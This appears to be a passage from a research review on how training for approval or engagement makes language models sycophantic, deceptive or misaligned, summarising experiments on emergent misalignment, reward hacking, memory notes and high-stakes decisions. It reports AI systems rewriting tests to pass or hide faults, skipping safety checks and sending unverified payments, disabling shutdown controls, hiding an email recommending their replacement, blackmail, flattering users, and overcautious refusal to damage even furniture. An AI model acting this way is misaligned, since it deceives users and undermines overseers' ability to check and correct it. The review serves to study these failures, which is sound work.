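El and Zou checked each text for harm by asking GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, questions about it. For sales pitches, they asked whether the text would probably count as an unfair or deceptive business practice. For speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant any number or statistic that was not in the source. "Populism" meant charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", and "unsafe encouragement" meant promoting dangerous or illegal acts. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the original model.

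| Harm and task | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populism, elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
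| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Nine of the ten rows show an increase, but most of the rates are low. The largest relative rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where posts with an unsupported number rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. Llama's fell from about 80 to about 57, still more than Qwen's. The errors can also be small. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model's post put the figure at 80.

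The figures in El and Zou's abstract are harder to interpret, because it mostly pairs a gain from one trained model with a harm from another. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. The 4.9% gain in votes also comes from Llama after text feedback, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4% in votes. Only the social media figures describe a single model, and that model had the largest rise in disinformation of all. The gains are percentage points above an even split of the comparisons.

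El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, describing its members only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models won at least as often on average, but the harms were less consistent, so what a model learns to do for approval depends on the audience. On average, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, disinformation in speeches did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

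It is also unclear how much of the harm came from approval. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won no more often than before, yet misrepresentation rose from about 9 pitches to about 15. A control copy trained on a randomly chosen text from each pair would help settle this, but El and Zou compare the trained models only with the originals and each other.

El and Zou's subtitle uses the term "emergent misalignment" for the result, which other researchers reserve for bad behaviour well outside the trained task. They looked for harm only in the task each model had trained on. Each exchange ended after the model wrote one paragraph and the audience voted, so the model had no obstacle to adapt to and no later step to plan for. The results bear on whether competition for approval makes a model less honest at its job, but they don't show how the same model would act in a high-stakes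 setting, such as one where it had access to a company's backups.

### Where sycophancy comes from

The same simulated audience led Qwen to invent more numbers in its posts and Llama to invent fewer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general condition that could explain such differences. They study *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains to score well with the reward model while staying fairly close to its original behaviour. In an idealised version of this process, the trained chatbot gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

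$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original chatbot, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes. A trait becomes more common if the original chatbot's answers with that trait tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$ than its other answers.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot agrees 20% of the time before training. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user, training with $\beta = 1$ raises agreement to 40%, and $\beta = 2$ raises it to 65%. If correcting the user earns one point more, $\beta = 1$ lowers agreement to 8%. A chatbot that agreed only 0.1% of the time before training would still agree less than 0.3% of the time after training with $\beta = 1$, even if the reward favoured agreement.

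The same reasoning applies to choosing the best of several answers, which is close to what El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning does with two. If posts with invented numbers lose to other posts slightly more often than they win, training on the winners will make them rarer. Llama's fall from 7.78% to 6.64% is about what would happen if such posts won 42% of the time. Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% after text feedback is harder to explain this way, because picking the winner of two posts can at most double the share with an invented number, to about 3.3%. If Qwen's rate on the training articles was similar to that on the test articles, something other than copying the winners contributed, perhaps the training on the characters' comments or fine-tuning in general.

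Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias towards agreement to the people who compare answers. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create this bias, and it depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer as well as how often. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, and the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The standard reward model adds up log-odds, so the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones and the model rewards correction on average.

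Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and for each question they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers per question increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

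Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that training on preferences is not the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models of three to eight billion parameters, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released copies saved at each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then trained on example conversations and then on preferences between answers. At each stage, Yang and colleagues measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinions, and how much it flattered users who asked for personal advice.

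Sycophancy was already high before preference training began. On the advice test, the models scored between 41% and 53% after learning to predict text and between 75% and 84% after training on example conversations. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training then raised sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and made no difference in one. One of the largest increases, in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%, came in a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check rather than answers people approved of.

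Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanied agreement with the user. Strengthening this pattern generally made the model more sycophantic, though it had little effect on OLMo 3's open-ended answers. They then measured how strongly each training example produced the pattern. The example conversations produced it about as strongly as the preference data, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. But in all three models, the answers marked as preferred produced it more strongly than the rejected ones, as Shapira and colleagues would expect if raters lean towards agreement.

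The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues ask how much of a finished model's sycophancy was there before preference training, and Shapira and colleagues ask whether that training increases or reduces it. If the reward favours agreement on only a minority of questions, training could raise or lower sycophancy overall, as it did across the three open models. Preferences may also have influenced the models earlier than Yang and colleagues could detect, because larger preference-trained models wrote some of the example conversations, and a small model could have learned sycophancy by imitating them.

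Sycophancy in a finished chatbot is therefore poor evidence that training on approval caused it, which also makes episodes like the GPT‑4o update harder to interpret. Comparing the same model before and after such training, as Williams and colleagues did, is more informative. Yang and colleagues' results don't rule out user ratings as a cause, because the preference data they studied did not come from users rating their own conversations.

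Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that ratings from a chatbot's own users are worse than ratings from strangers. A person who asks about a false belief they hold may prefer an answer that agrees with them, both because it is pleasant to hear and because they think it is true. A stranger rating the same answer often won't share the belief. One way to test this would be to train two copies of a chatbot on the same conversations, one with the users' own ratings and the other with strangers' ratings.

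## Experiments on narrow training that changes wider behaviour

The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on approval carried a bad habit from one kind of conversation to another, but lying about a booking isn't very different from hiding the drawbacks of a risky plan. High-stakes tasks may have much less in common with the training task. Since 2025, several experiments that bear on disposition transfer have tested whether a habit learned in one narrow task changes a model's behaviour in unrelated ones. None of them uses engagement as the training signal, so their relevance depends on how closely their signals resemble engagement.

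### Insecure code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with insecure answers, then asked it 44 questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Merely wishing for more power did not count. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers, while a copy trained on secure code did not.

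Wang and colleagues found the same effect after training models on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each of these datasets caused more misalignment than the insecure code. A model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones, such as telling someone never to see a doctor.

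These models learned by copying complete bad answers, which contain much more information than a count of likes. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The training gave it only a score for each answer, and wrong answers scored higher. The model also became broadly misaligned, and a version without safety training became more so. A score alone can evidently cause the effect if it consistently rewards bad behaviour.

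The effect needs a fairly high share of bad examples. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code was insecure, or once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. The effect is also easy to reverse. A misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time after 35 training steps on secure code, and 0.5% of the time after the same amount of training on correct health advice. Preventing the effect may be harder. *Alignment Pretraining*, a paper from 2026, tested four models that had first learned from different mixtures of text about AI. All four, including those that had behaved best beforehand, became emergently misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets.

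### Learning to play a character

Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder* to investigate why fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about cars led it to suggest bank robbery. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates a model's internal activity into patterns called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. The researchers searched 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after the fine-tuning and selected 1,000 candidates. They then artificially strengthened or weakened these to see which ones changed the model's behaviour.

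The feature with the most control over misalignment, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic villain, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of terrible advice. Consistent with these findings, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy persona" instead of ChatGPT after training that rewarded wrong answers.

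Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, good and bad, as it learns to predict text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a character who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more likely, and it strengthens the character's other habits too. This is a third possibility besides the general drive for reward and the patchwork of local habits that Mallen discusses. It would let a habit spread across tasks even if the model had no goal that covered them all.

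Weighing evidence is a rough analogy for why some training examples might change wider behaviour more than others. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of writing as a careful assistant rather than a villain. The assistant writes insecure code 5% of the time and the villain 90%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of the villain by 18, and two of them raise its probability from 1% to about 77%. A secure example shifts the odds back, which would explain why mixing in good answers weakens the effect. An example that both characters would write equally often leaves the odds unchanged. The numbers are invented and fine-tuning does not literally calculate such odds, but if the analogy holds, the effect of training on posts that win an audience would depend on what kind of character tends to write them.

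### Learning to cheat on tests

Developers are more likely to cause reward hacking by accident, by rewarding a result that the model can fake, than to accidentally train a model on thousands of bad answers. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking in two models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programs that passed their tests by changing, skipping or memorising them. They also examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because its grader did not detect when it altered the tests. By the end of training, it cheated about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never tried to.

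Both cheating models scored 0% on the 44 questions, as did the copies that had not learned to cheat. Anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the habit did not spread. Wang and colleagues then ran three more tests:

- **Tool deception.** The model gets a question that it could answer only with a tool it doesn't have. The test measures whether it confidently gives an answer anyway.
- **Oversight sabotage.** The model has a goal, such as making its own software more efficient, and can achieve it by removing safety checks.
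- **Invented facts.** The model gets questions about events that happened after its training data ends.

The cheating GPT-4o did substantially worse than its honest counterpart on all three. The cheating o3-mini did worse on the first two but not on invented facts. The toxic persona feature was also more active in the cheating GPT-4o, though less so than in the models trained on bad advice.

A model that presents a rigged program as finished work seems to have learned something closer to bluffing than to malice. Bluffing would not show up in the model's answer to a question about ruling the world, but it could appear when the model lacks a tool or a safety check blocks it. Deception about tools closely resembles the booking assistant's lie.

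Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a broader effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests expected wrong answers, hinted at ways to cheat, and rewarded it for passing. Within 24 training steps, it was cheating almost every time. They then tested it in simulated situations with much higher stakes. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and learned that the firm would expand the model's role if one more human manager broke the rules, which gave it a reason to fabricate a violation. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI.

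Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misbehaviour into a single score. Across five training runs, the cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than models that had not learned to cheat. These scores are not the rate of any one behaviour, such as blackmail, but they are evidence that learning to cheat on small programming exercises can make a model more likely to do serious harm in a simulation.

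The effect depended on how the training presented the cheating. In some runs, Jose and Stastny added a sentence to the model's instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to. Perhaps a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, and so does not learn to act like someone who breaks rules. The method may not work on every model, however. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in a similar experiment.

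Jose and Stastny also tried to convince a model that cheating was acceptable before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterwards, the model spoke favourably of cheating and defended this view in debate. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. They suspect that the documents strengthened the association between cheating and misalignment that the training was meant to break. The model's stated approval of cheating did not reliably indicate how learning to cheat would affect it.

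### What a model learns before it cheats

Cheating may develop gradually. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed models through training on programming problems with flawed tests. A model could pass without solving the problem, for example by returning an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of cheating programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass a limited test, and how it could pass without being correct. Their main score was the share of programs for which the model gave clear answers to all three questions.

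In a model with 14 billion parameters, this score passed 0.35 around step 124. Regular cheating, defined as at least 25% of solutions, began about 40 steps later, and the rate eventually reached 65%. At step 40, the model's reasoning described 82% of its cheating programs as correct, but by step 200 it described only 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. A model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly learned to recognise the flaws and cheated only 8% of the time.

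Beigi and colleagues then replaced the large model's flawed tests with accurate ones. Its cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but it still recognised the flaws almost as well as before. When the flawed tests returned, regular cheating resumed after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. In another version they fixed two of the three flaws, and the model switched to exploiting the third. A developer who repairs a measure may therefore stop the cheating without removing the model's ability to spot flaws. That ability isn't harmful in itself, since a good code reviewer needs it too, and having it doesn't show that a model is disposed to cheat.

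They also asked the model questions from the same source as OpenAI's 44. Versions of the model with higher recognition scores gave more misaligned answers, and differences in the score accounted for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). This may be compatible with the 0% that Wang and colleagues found, because a strong correlation can accompany a small effect. If misaligned answers rose from none to 2% as the recognition score rose, the points could still lie close to a line. Wang and colleagues also used a stricter grader than the original research did. The recognition score and the rate of misaligned answers both increased during training, so the correlation does not show that learning about the tests caused the misalignment.

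### Cheating in finished models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, studied models that developers had already released. They built eight tests for specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, and used them to compare four pairs of open-weight models. One model in each pair had received extra reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, mostly on problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and code.

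In every pair, the model with this extra training exploited the tests more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on others. A 43% increase would take a model from exploiting 20% of its opportunities to about 29%. The behaviour therefore seems strongest on tasks similar to those used in training, though it also appears on other tasks.

One of the non-coding tests is the closest to engagement because it involves customer ratings. A customer service agent must end every conversation with a rating link, and the test checks whether the agent leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for satisfied ones. In another test, an assistant sorts a user's emails and can hide one that recommends replacing it with a better assistant. An AI could use either behaviour to protect a score, by controlling who gives it or what they know.

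Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had learned to cheat during training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely. Some models without the extra training struggled to complete the harder tasks, so they had less chance to cheat. Telling models not to use a particular exploit usually reduced cheating, though developers can only forbid the exploits they think of. The instruction almost eliminated cheating in a test where the model could meet a sales quota by recording invalid sales.

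### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

A model can also learn a habit from examples that do not show it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo 3, which Yang and colleagues also tested for sycophancy, learned from preferences between pairs of answers. They asked the seven-billion-parameter version 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

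OLMo 3's developers created much of its preference data by labelling every answer from a large model as preferred and every answer from a small one as rejected, without having anyone compare them. The large model was generally better, but it also gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on this part of the data alone raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave in to users to 35%, and swapping the labels lowered it to 0.6%.

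The mathematics of the training method helps to explain this. It adjusts the model as if each answer $y$ had a reward, and the reward that best fits these labels is

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the preferred and the rejected model would write $y$. This reward favours anything the large model is more likely to write, including things that never appear in the training pairs. Giving in to a user would earn roughly $\ln 22.5$, or 3.1. Across 15 models that Blank and colleagues trained with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy.

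The data contained almost nothing that a person would recognise as sycophancy. Only 11 examples (0.004%) involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give in to a false objection in any of them. Preferred answers agreed with users about as rarely as rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one of the two answers accepted a user's false claim, it was the preferred answer in the developers' data just 10.6% of the time. So the increase can't have come from labels that favoured agreement, which is the cause Shapira and colleagues describe. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not help.

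Training models only to imitate the preferred answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as preference training did, so the contrast between preferred and rejected answers matters. Tülu 3's developers chose answers from many different models, and its sycophancy fell slightly during preference training. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the same large and small models, sycophancy more than doubled. They tested only whether models gave up correct answers, so their results don't show that other kinds of misconduct would spread in this way.

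In training for engagement, this route matters most when the preferred and rejected texts come from different authors. Williams and colleagues and El and Zou both compared outputs from the same model, so it is unlikely to have had much effect in their experiments. The risk would be greater if a company trained a bot to write like popular accounts and unlike unpopular ones, because the bot could learn other tendencies of the popular accounts even if none of the posts in its training data showed them.

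### How closely engagement resembles cheating

In the experiments on bad advice and cheating, the rewarded behaviour is plainly wrong, because the user wanted sound advice or a working program. A model can often please an audience without failing anyone in this way. If a joke wins reposts because it is funny, an honest comedian could have written it as easily as a con artist, so rewarding it should do little to teach the model a con artist's other habits.

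Engagement can still reward plainly bad behaviour. The therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use was trained in much the same way as the models Wang and colleagues trained to give bad health advice, so it might be expected to change in similar ways. There is less reason to expect this of the social media models that El and Zou trained. Even in the model whose posts got worse, fewer than 5% of posts contained an invented number. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but their main test detected no misalignment at that level.

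*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), counts both sycophancy and tampering with tests as reward hacking, but places them at opposite ends of a four-level scale. At the lowest level, a model exaggerates features that tend to win approval, such as length or flattery. At the highest, it alters the tests, logs or tools that people use to check its work. Most of the coding experiments involve deliberately getting round a test, while much of the behaviour that wins engagement belongs at the low end of the scale.

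Weak signals from many posts could still add up. If each of Quip's winning posts were 1.1 times as likely to come from a con artist as from an honest comedian, one post would hardly matter, but 50 would multiply the odds that the writer was a con artist by about 117. This assumes the posts are independent evidence, which near-identical jokes would not be. Blank and colleagues showed that a real model can learn from a faint pattern spread over many harmless-looking examples, though that pattern came from a large and consistent difference between two authors.

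The effect may also depend on what the operator allows. If the operator tells Quip that its stories are fiction, inventing one breaks no rule, and the instruction might work like an inoculation prompt. If the operator requires true stories, as El and Zou did, each invented story that wins reposts rewards Quip for disobeying. A researcher could train one copy of Quip under each instruction, reward the same invented stories in both, and compare how often the two copies report a failed backup as a success.

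Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic and found that misalignment rose by less than five points. This suggests that sycophancy does not, by itself, spread nearly as far as cheating did in Jose and Stastny's experiment. But the sycophantic models also became more sensitive to signs that they were in a test, so even this small rise is hard to interpret. They might have hidden some of their misbehaviour, or they might have misbehaved because they thought safety researchers wanted to see it, as Baek and colleagues suspect of models in such tests.

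## Experiments that compare low and high stakes

An agent that behaves well when the stakes are low may behave differently when they are high. Researchers can test this without training a model, by giving the same agent low-stakes and high-stakes versions of a decision. The experiments so far don't involve engagement, but they are relevant because any argument for disposition transfer has to include the claim that a habit persists when the stakes rise.

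### Notes from routine chores

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents with *persistent memory*, a file of the agent's own notes that loads at the start of every later session. They first gave the agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file or revoking an unused access token. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the job and wrote itself a note.

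In a new session, the same model loaded its note and faced one of 300 simulated tasks. In 200 of them, inspecting the situation would reveal a reason to check with the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but the model could run an optional check that would reveal the problem. A language model rated the stakes out of ten, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

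Without notes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. In one case, a user told Sonnet not to ask before deleting some benchmark results, and Sonnet wrote a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A later task was to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an account nobody had verified. Sonnet applied it unchecked in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

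The agents also skipped checks that they could have run without interrupting anyone, so permission to stop asking doesn't explain all of this. Notes from coding chores affected everyday tasks, such as cancelling a carer's visit, about as much as they affected coding. When the user had asked the agent only to prioritise speed, Sonnet still acted unsafely in 51% to 72% of runs and Opus in 13% to 28%.

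Part of the problem was that the agents, when writing their notes, often turned a remark about one file into a rule about everything. A model compared 599 notes with the original instructions and judged 93% of the notes to be broader. But even the narrower notes led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest ones. When Sonnet and Opus loaded a full transcript of the chore instead of a note, they still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs. A supervisor therefore can't rely on an agent's notes to predict what it will do.

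Newer models were less affected. On the tasks where the agent should have consulted the user, notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from about 1% to about 16% in Claude Opus 4.8, and to only 5% in Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was more susceptible to a different habit. In a second experiment, agents repaired ten outdated tests of correct code, and often noted that failing tests should be updated. They then encountered correct tests that failed because a safeguard in the code was broken. In 41% of runs with notes, compared with 5% without, Opus 4.8 rewrote the test so that it no longer detected the fault. One of the faults gave unknown users administrator rights. Across five models, agents with notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 runs, and agents without notes hid it in none of 15.

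The habit in these experiments was stored in a text file. The models' parameters did not change, and the same models acted safely without the file. Quip, the imaginary joke bot, was shaped by fine-tuning instead, but an agent like Quip could also have such a file. If its operator got tired of approving jokes and told it to post without asking, Quip might write in the file that the operator does not want to review posts, and later announce that a bank will not open tomorrow. The operator's permission would cause this, rather than the likes.

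Liang and colleagues also studied notes about what users wanted to hear, which are closer to approval. After users in distress had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's own poem to a better one in 55% of cases, up from 21%, and missed 29% of the errors in users' mathematics, up from 22%. When users had instead complained that soft feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The agents seem to have over-applied whatever the user had asked for, with no particular tendency towards flattery.

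These rates do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Liang and colleagues designed every later task so that the note should not apply to it. Nearly all the later tasks were also high-stakes. A note might have influenced a second low-stakes chore even more, which would mean that higher stakes made the agents more careful, though not careful enough. Testing this requires changing the stakes while keeping the rest of the decision the same.

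### Raising the importance of the task

In these experiments, "stakes" can mean *goal stakes*, which is how much depends on completing the task, or *harm severity*, which is how much damage an action would do. Telling an agent that a report must be finished tonight raises the goal stakes, while adding that the quickest way to finish would expose patients' records raises the harm severity. An action is high-stakes if the harm it would do is severe, and an agent could take such an action in pursuit of a trivial goal.

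*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied the stakes of the goal. It gave ten models seven tasks in simulated computer systems, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down services and ask for a budget extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to submit work through someone else's account or to disable the controls that are about to shut a machine down.

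Each task had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, making 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.5 had none. In about a fifth of the 86, the task version allowed the shortcut, so the agent did not break a rule.

In the basic version, which forbade the shortcut and left the official route open, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. Describing the task as critical made no difference, and adding an existential framing lowered the rate by half a percentage point. Blocking the official route raised the rate to 37 of 210 runs, an increase of 15.7 points. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 points less often if it did not help them finish the task.

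It would be a mistake to conclude that agents don't respond to how much a task matters. With the official route open, the agents completed about 96% of tasks through it. If finishing is worth $V$, the official route succeeds with probability $p$ and the shortcut with probability $q$, the shortcut's advantage is

$$(q - p)V.$$

Suppose the shortcut always works and finishing the task is worth 100 units. If the official route succeeds with probability $p = 0.96$, taking the shortcut gains an agent 4 units on average, and doubling the task's importance raises that gain to 8. If the official route is blocked, $p$ is zero, the shortcut gains 100 units, and doubling the importance raises the gain to 200. The task's importance should therefore matter most when the official route fails, but none of the eight versions combined a critical task with a blocked route.

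The experiment also had little power to detect a small effect. With 4 shortcuts in each group of 210 runs, the result is compatible with a true increase of about 2.6 percentage points, even if every run were independent. That increase would more than double the baseline rate.

In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on three tasks, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept the official route blocked and tested ways to discourage the shortcut. The models took it in 13 of 18 runs without these measures. That fell to 4 of 18 when the instructions reminded them to report obstacles, and to the same number when reporting an obstacle counted as an acceptable way to finish. Both measures made it easier to fail honestly without making the tasks less important.

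*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models management decisions with only two options, one that met a business goal by harming people and one that avoided the harm but performed worse. In one farming example, the more productive option would cause minor injuries among the workers. The benefit of the harmful option was 10% in some scenarios and 50% in others. GPT‑4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Qwen models chose harm more often when the benefit was larger, as expected from the argument about blocked routes. GPT‑5 and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely chose harm in either case, and the size of the benefit made little difference.

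Adding "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters" had a much larger effect. The share of scenarios in which Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided harm fell from 56% to under 1%. GPT‑4o fell from 44% to 9%, and Sonnet 4 only from 96% to 90%. But this instruction both raises the goal stakes and tells the model to ignore the harm. A model that obeys it may be doing what the user seems to want, much as a sycophantic chatbot does.

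### Raising the severity of the harm

Simhi and colleagues also varied how many people the harmful option would affect. Every model avoided harm more often when the figure was 15% than when it was 5%. The models were also more careful in the kinds of scenario human raters had judged more harmful. Judging these models by the milder cases would therefore overstate how dangerous they were in the graver ones, at least when the benefit stayed the same.

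Some of this caution was indiscriminate. In control scenarios where the productive option would damage only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, Sonnet 4 chose that option just 13% of the time. A model that protects furniture instead of completing its task may avoid harming people because it avoids anything described as damage. If so, its good record depends on the danger being described. The agents with notes skipped the checks that would have revealed the danger, so they never reached the point where this caution could apply.

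In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested whether models apply professional rules consistently as the consequences become more serious. They wrote matched pairs of low- and high-stakes cases in medicine, law, finance and national security, with the same rule applying to both cases in a pair. For example, a doctor has a duty to be candid with a patient even about minor facts. They asked twelve models what they would do or advise, and used three language models to judge whether each answer followed the professional codes.

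On average, 93.7% of the conduct was appropriate at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. The gap stayed between 9 and 11 percentage points when Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used any one of the three judges alone. Most of the gap came from particular combinations of model, profession and value. Of the 144 combinations, 38 were more than 20 points better at high stakes and 5 were more than 20 points worse.

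The most extreme results were in medicine. Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% on telling patients what they were entitled to know when the stakes were high, but 8.8% when the information seemed unimportant. However, ten of the twelve models broke patient confidentiality more often when the stakes were high, although the rule was to keep the patient's secret in both versions. Gemma 3 27B scored 92.5% on confidentiality at low stakes and 30.0% at high stakes.

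Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that a tendency to disclose more as the situation seems more serious could explain both results. Disclosing more is right when the duty is to inform the patient and wrong when it is to keep a secret. Someone who tested only low-stakes cases would think Llama far less candid than it is in serious ones, and would think Gemma trustworthy with secrets. Knowing the average gap of ten points would not correct either mistake.

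The models were answering hypothetical questions, and no doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the reference rules, so "appropriate" means only that an answer agreed with the codes as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi read them. The models also had no goal that conflicted with the rule, whereas an agent rewarded for keeping users engaged might have a reason to withhold bad news, even when it was serious.

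### Weighing goals against harms

In realistic cases, an agent often has something to gain from doing harm. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) examined when one older open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, does harm to protect its goal. The study paired 14 goals with 18 harms to produce 252 conflicts, in which the model had to either commit the harm to preserve its goal or refuse and lose it. Well-known safety tests have the same structure, including one in which a model can blackmail an executive who plans to replace it.

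They first measured goals and harms separately. The model compared pairs of goals and judged which would be worse to lose, and compared pairs of harms and judged which was more severe. From these answers they gave each goal an importance score and each harm a severity score, using a method similar to rating chess players from the results of their games. The scores agreed with the direction of at least 98% of the comparisons. They then tested whether the scores could predict what the model would choose when a goal and a harm conflicted, with the rule

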